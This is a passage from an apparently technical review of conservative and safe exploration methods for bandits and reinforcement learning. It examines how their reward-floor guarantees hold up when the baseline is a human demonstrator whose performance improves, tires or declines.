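The theorem treats μ₀ as a constant. The earlier operator's success rate rises evenly from 0.60 to 0.90, with an average of 0.75. A floor based on that average is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 successes per round, while a floor based on her present rate is 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. Over 1,000 rounds, the lower floor allows up to 225 fewer successes than she would achieve at her present rate, and the higher floor allows up to 90 fewer. The algorithm would satisfy the theorem throughout, because its value for μ₀ was not updated as she improved.

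Estimating μ₀ during deployment doesn't fix this, because the algorithm averages over all default rounds so far, and its estimate lags behind the demonstrator's current performance like any other pooled estimate. Wu and colleagues also consider alternatives whose rewards change arbitrarily, even in the way that hurts the learner most, but they still assume the default's reward is constant.

Collecting new training data raises the same problem. In *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, Zhu and Kveton (2021) look for the policy that explores as much as possible while keeping at least a fraction α of the current policy's expected reward. If nothing is known about the rewards, the new policy must choose every action at least α times as often as the current one. In their example, α is 0.8 and the current policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.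 The best exploring policy chooses them with probabilities 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. Suppose the current policy is a person who has since started choosing the third action 80 per cent of the time. If only that action earns a reward, the exploring policy keeps 60 per cent (0.48/0.80) of her current expected reward instead of the promised 80 per cent.

### A floor that moves with the baseline

Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, come closer to a changing demonstrator. Their floor adds up the baseline's expected reward round by round:

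Σ r(a_i) ≥ (1 − α) · Σ r(b_i) after every round

where a_i is the learner's action in round i, b_i is the action the baseline would have taken, and r is the expected reward in that round's circumstances. In the first version of their algorithm, the learner knows r(b_i). In the second, it sees only the action b_i and has to estimate its reward. It assumes that every reward is a weighted sum of known features with fixed but unknown weights. Before trying something new, it uses the highest plausible rewards for the baseline actions it didn't follow and the lowest plausible ones for the actions it took.

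Kazerouni and colleagues prove that both versions of their algorithm keep to the floor with high probability and fall back on the baseline only a limited number of times, however long they run. The proofs use the baseline's action in each round and a lower limit on its reward. They don't seem to require that the same rule produced every action, so a clinician could change her prescribing habits and the floor would change with them. She could also learn from earlier results, because the condition on the noise allows for dependence on the past. This is an inference from the proofs, and the paper describes the baseline as a company's existing strategy.

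The arrangement has two practical limits when the demonstrator is a person. She must look at every case and state what she would do, even when the system acts instead. A clinician could enter a prescription that the system might replace, but a teleoperator can hardly state a whole movement in advance. The weights must also stay fixed, so that the same action in the same circumstances always earns the same expected reward. The floor can therefore track improvements in her judgement, but not a decline in how well she carries out the same action when she is tired.

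Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, adapt the idea to systems that show a user two items and observe only which one she prefers. An item's score is its probability of beating the best item available. The scores of the better item in each displayed pair are added up, and this total must stay above a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's total. The learner receives a baseline item in each round and can use known bounds on its score instead of the exact value. When the budget runs out, the system shows the baseline item next to an informative alternative, so it still learns from the user's choice. The pair is safe whatever the alternative is, because only the better item counts.

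A dispatcher's current suggestion could serve as the baseline item, so the floor would depend on her present judgement. The method still assumes that each item's usefulness follows a fixed function. It also counts only the better of the two items, which is reasonable when a user can choose between them but not when a robot carries out a single movement.

Other extensions keep a known baseline. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) applies the approach to deep reinforcement learning but still compares the learner with one known policy. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) enforces the floor in each round separately and assumes the learner is given the baseline's action and reward.

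### When the fallback is a person

Falling back on the default in Conservative UCB always rebuilds the budget, but falling back on a person may not. Suppose the team sets the floor at 0.81 because the operator succeeds with 90 per cent of cans when fresh, but by the afternoon her success rate is 0.70. The algorithm still adds 0.09 to its recorded budget for each fallback round, while the real budget falls by 0.11. After 100 such rounds, the recorded budget has grown by 9 successes and the real one has shrunk by 11, so the algorithm will later take risks based on a surplus that doesn't exist.

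A floor that moves with her would be 0.63 in the afternoon, and each fallback round would add 0.07. Falling back on her would then always be safe by definition, but the standard would drop whenever her performance does. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) instead uses a fixed reward threshold, and the room for exploration is the difference between the baseline's reward and that threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, the operator leaves room of 0.10 when she is fresh but is below the threshold when she is tired. The team would then need a second operator or a break, because no algorithm can make her a safe fallback while she is tired.

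In *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020), the fallback explores by combining the baseline's action with a small random change. The permitted size of the change is proportional to the lowest reward the baseline is assumed to earn, so the proof no longer applies if a tired demonstrator's reward falls below that minimum.

In tasks with several steps, the learner can also hand control to the baseline in a bad state. Garcelon and colleagues point out that playing the baseline may then fail to rebuild the budget. For example, if the robot wedges a can into a corner before calling the operator, her usual success rate overstates what she can still achieve. Garcelon and colleagues therefore compare the learner's expected total reward with what the baseline would have earned if it had been in control from the start.

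They considered a floor on the rewards actually received but rejected it, because even the best policy can have a run of bad luck. To allow for that, the floor would have to be loosened by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of steps. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) does use such a floor, but in a simpler setting where the default earns a known constant reward, whereas an operator's results vary even when her skill stays the same.

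For their main algorithm, Garcelon and colleagues assume that the baseline's long-run average reward is known, as is how much its total reward depends on the starting state. They also sketch how to estimate both, but call the result very pessimistic. They prove that the floor holds at every step with probability at least 1 − 2δ/5, and that regret grows with the square root of the number of steps. The number of steps spent on the baseline may grow at the same rate, whereas it stays bounded in Kazerouni and colleagues' method. In a simulated inventory problem, the conservative algorithm never fell below the floor, while the ordinary one often did early on.

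For fixed-length episodes, a changing baseline could be the sum of the demonstrator's expected returns for each episode, rather than a single expected return multiplied by the number of episodes. But when the robot handles an episode, nobody sees what the demonstrator would have done.

The robot could be compared with either of two versions of the operator in those unseen episodes. If she had handled all 1,000 cans, she would have continued to improve. If the robot handled 900 of them, she may have lost practice. Comparing the robot with the operator she would have become is closer to the condition of Garcelon and colleagues, but nobody can observe that operator. The operator who exists can be tested, but the robot may have made her worse by taking over her work, which would lower the standard it has to match. The first comparison better measures what the employer gave up by using the robot,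 if it could return to fully human work. The second is more relevant to deciding who should handle the next can.

Regular check episodes can measure the existing operator, but slowly. If she handles every tenth can, it takes 2,000 cans to collect 200 returns from her, and the margin of 0.09 then applies to her average over a period in which she may have changed again. More frequent checks give a fresher estimate and keep her in practice, but they reduce use of the robot. An outdated estimate is especially risky under the episode-wise constraint of *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, which doesn't let a surplus from earlier episodes offset a later shortfall.

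The team must choose a reference again when it retrains the robot on the robot's own log, where the most recent behaviour is the robot's. If each update may be 0.05 worse than the last, ten updates could lower the success rate by 0.50 even if every update meets its guarantee. Simão and colleagues leave such sequences of updates to future work. Comparing every update with the operator's original measured performance would prevent the losses from adding up, provided that the task stays the same.
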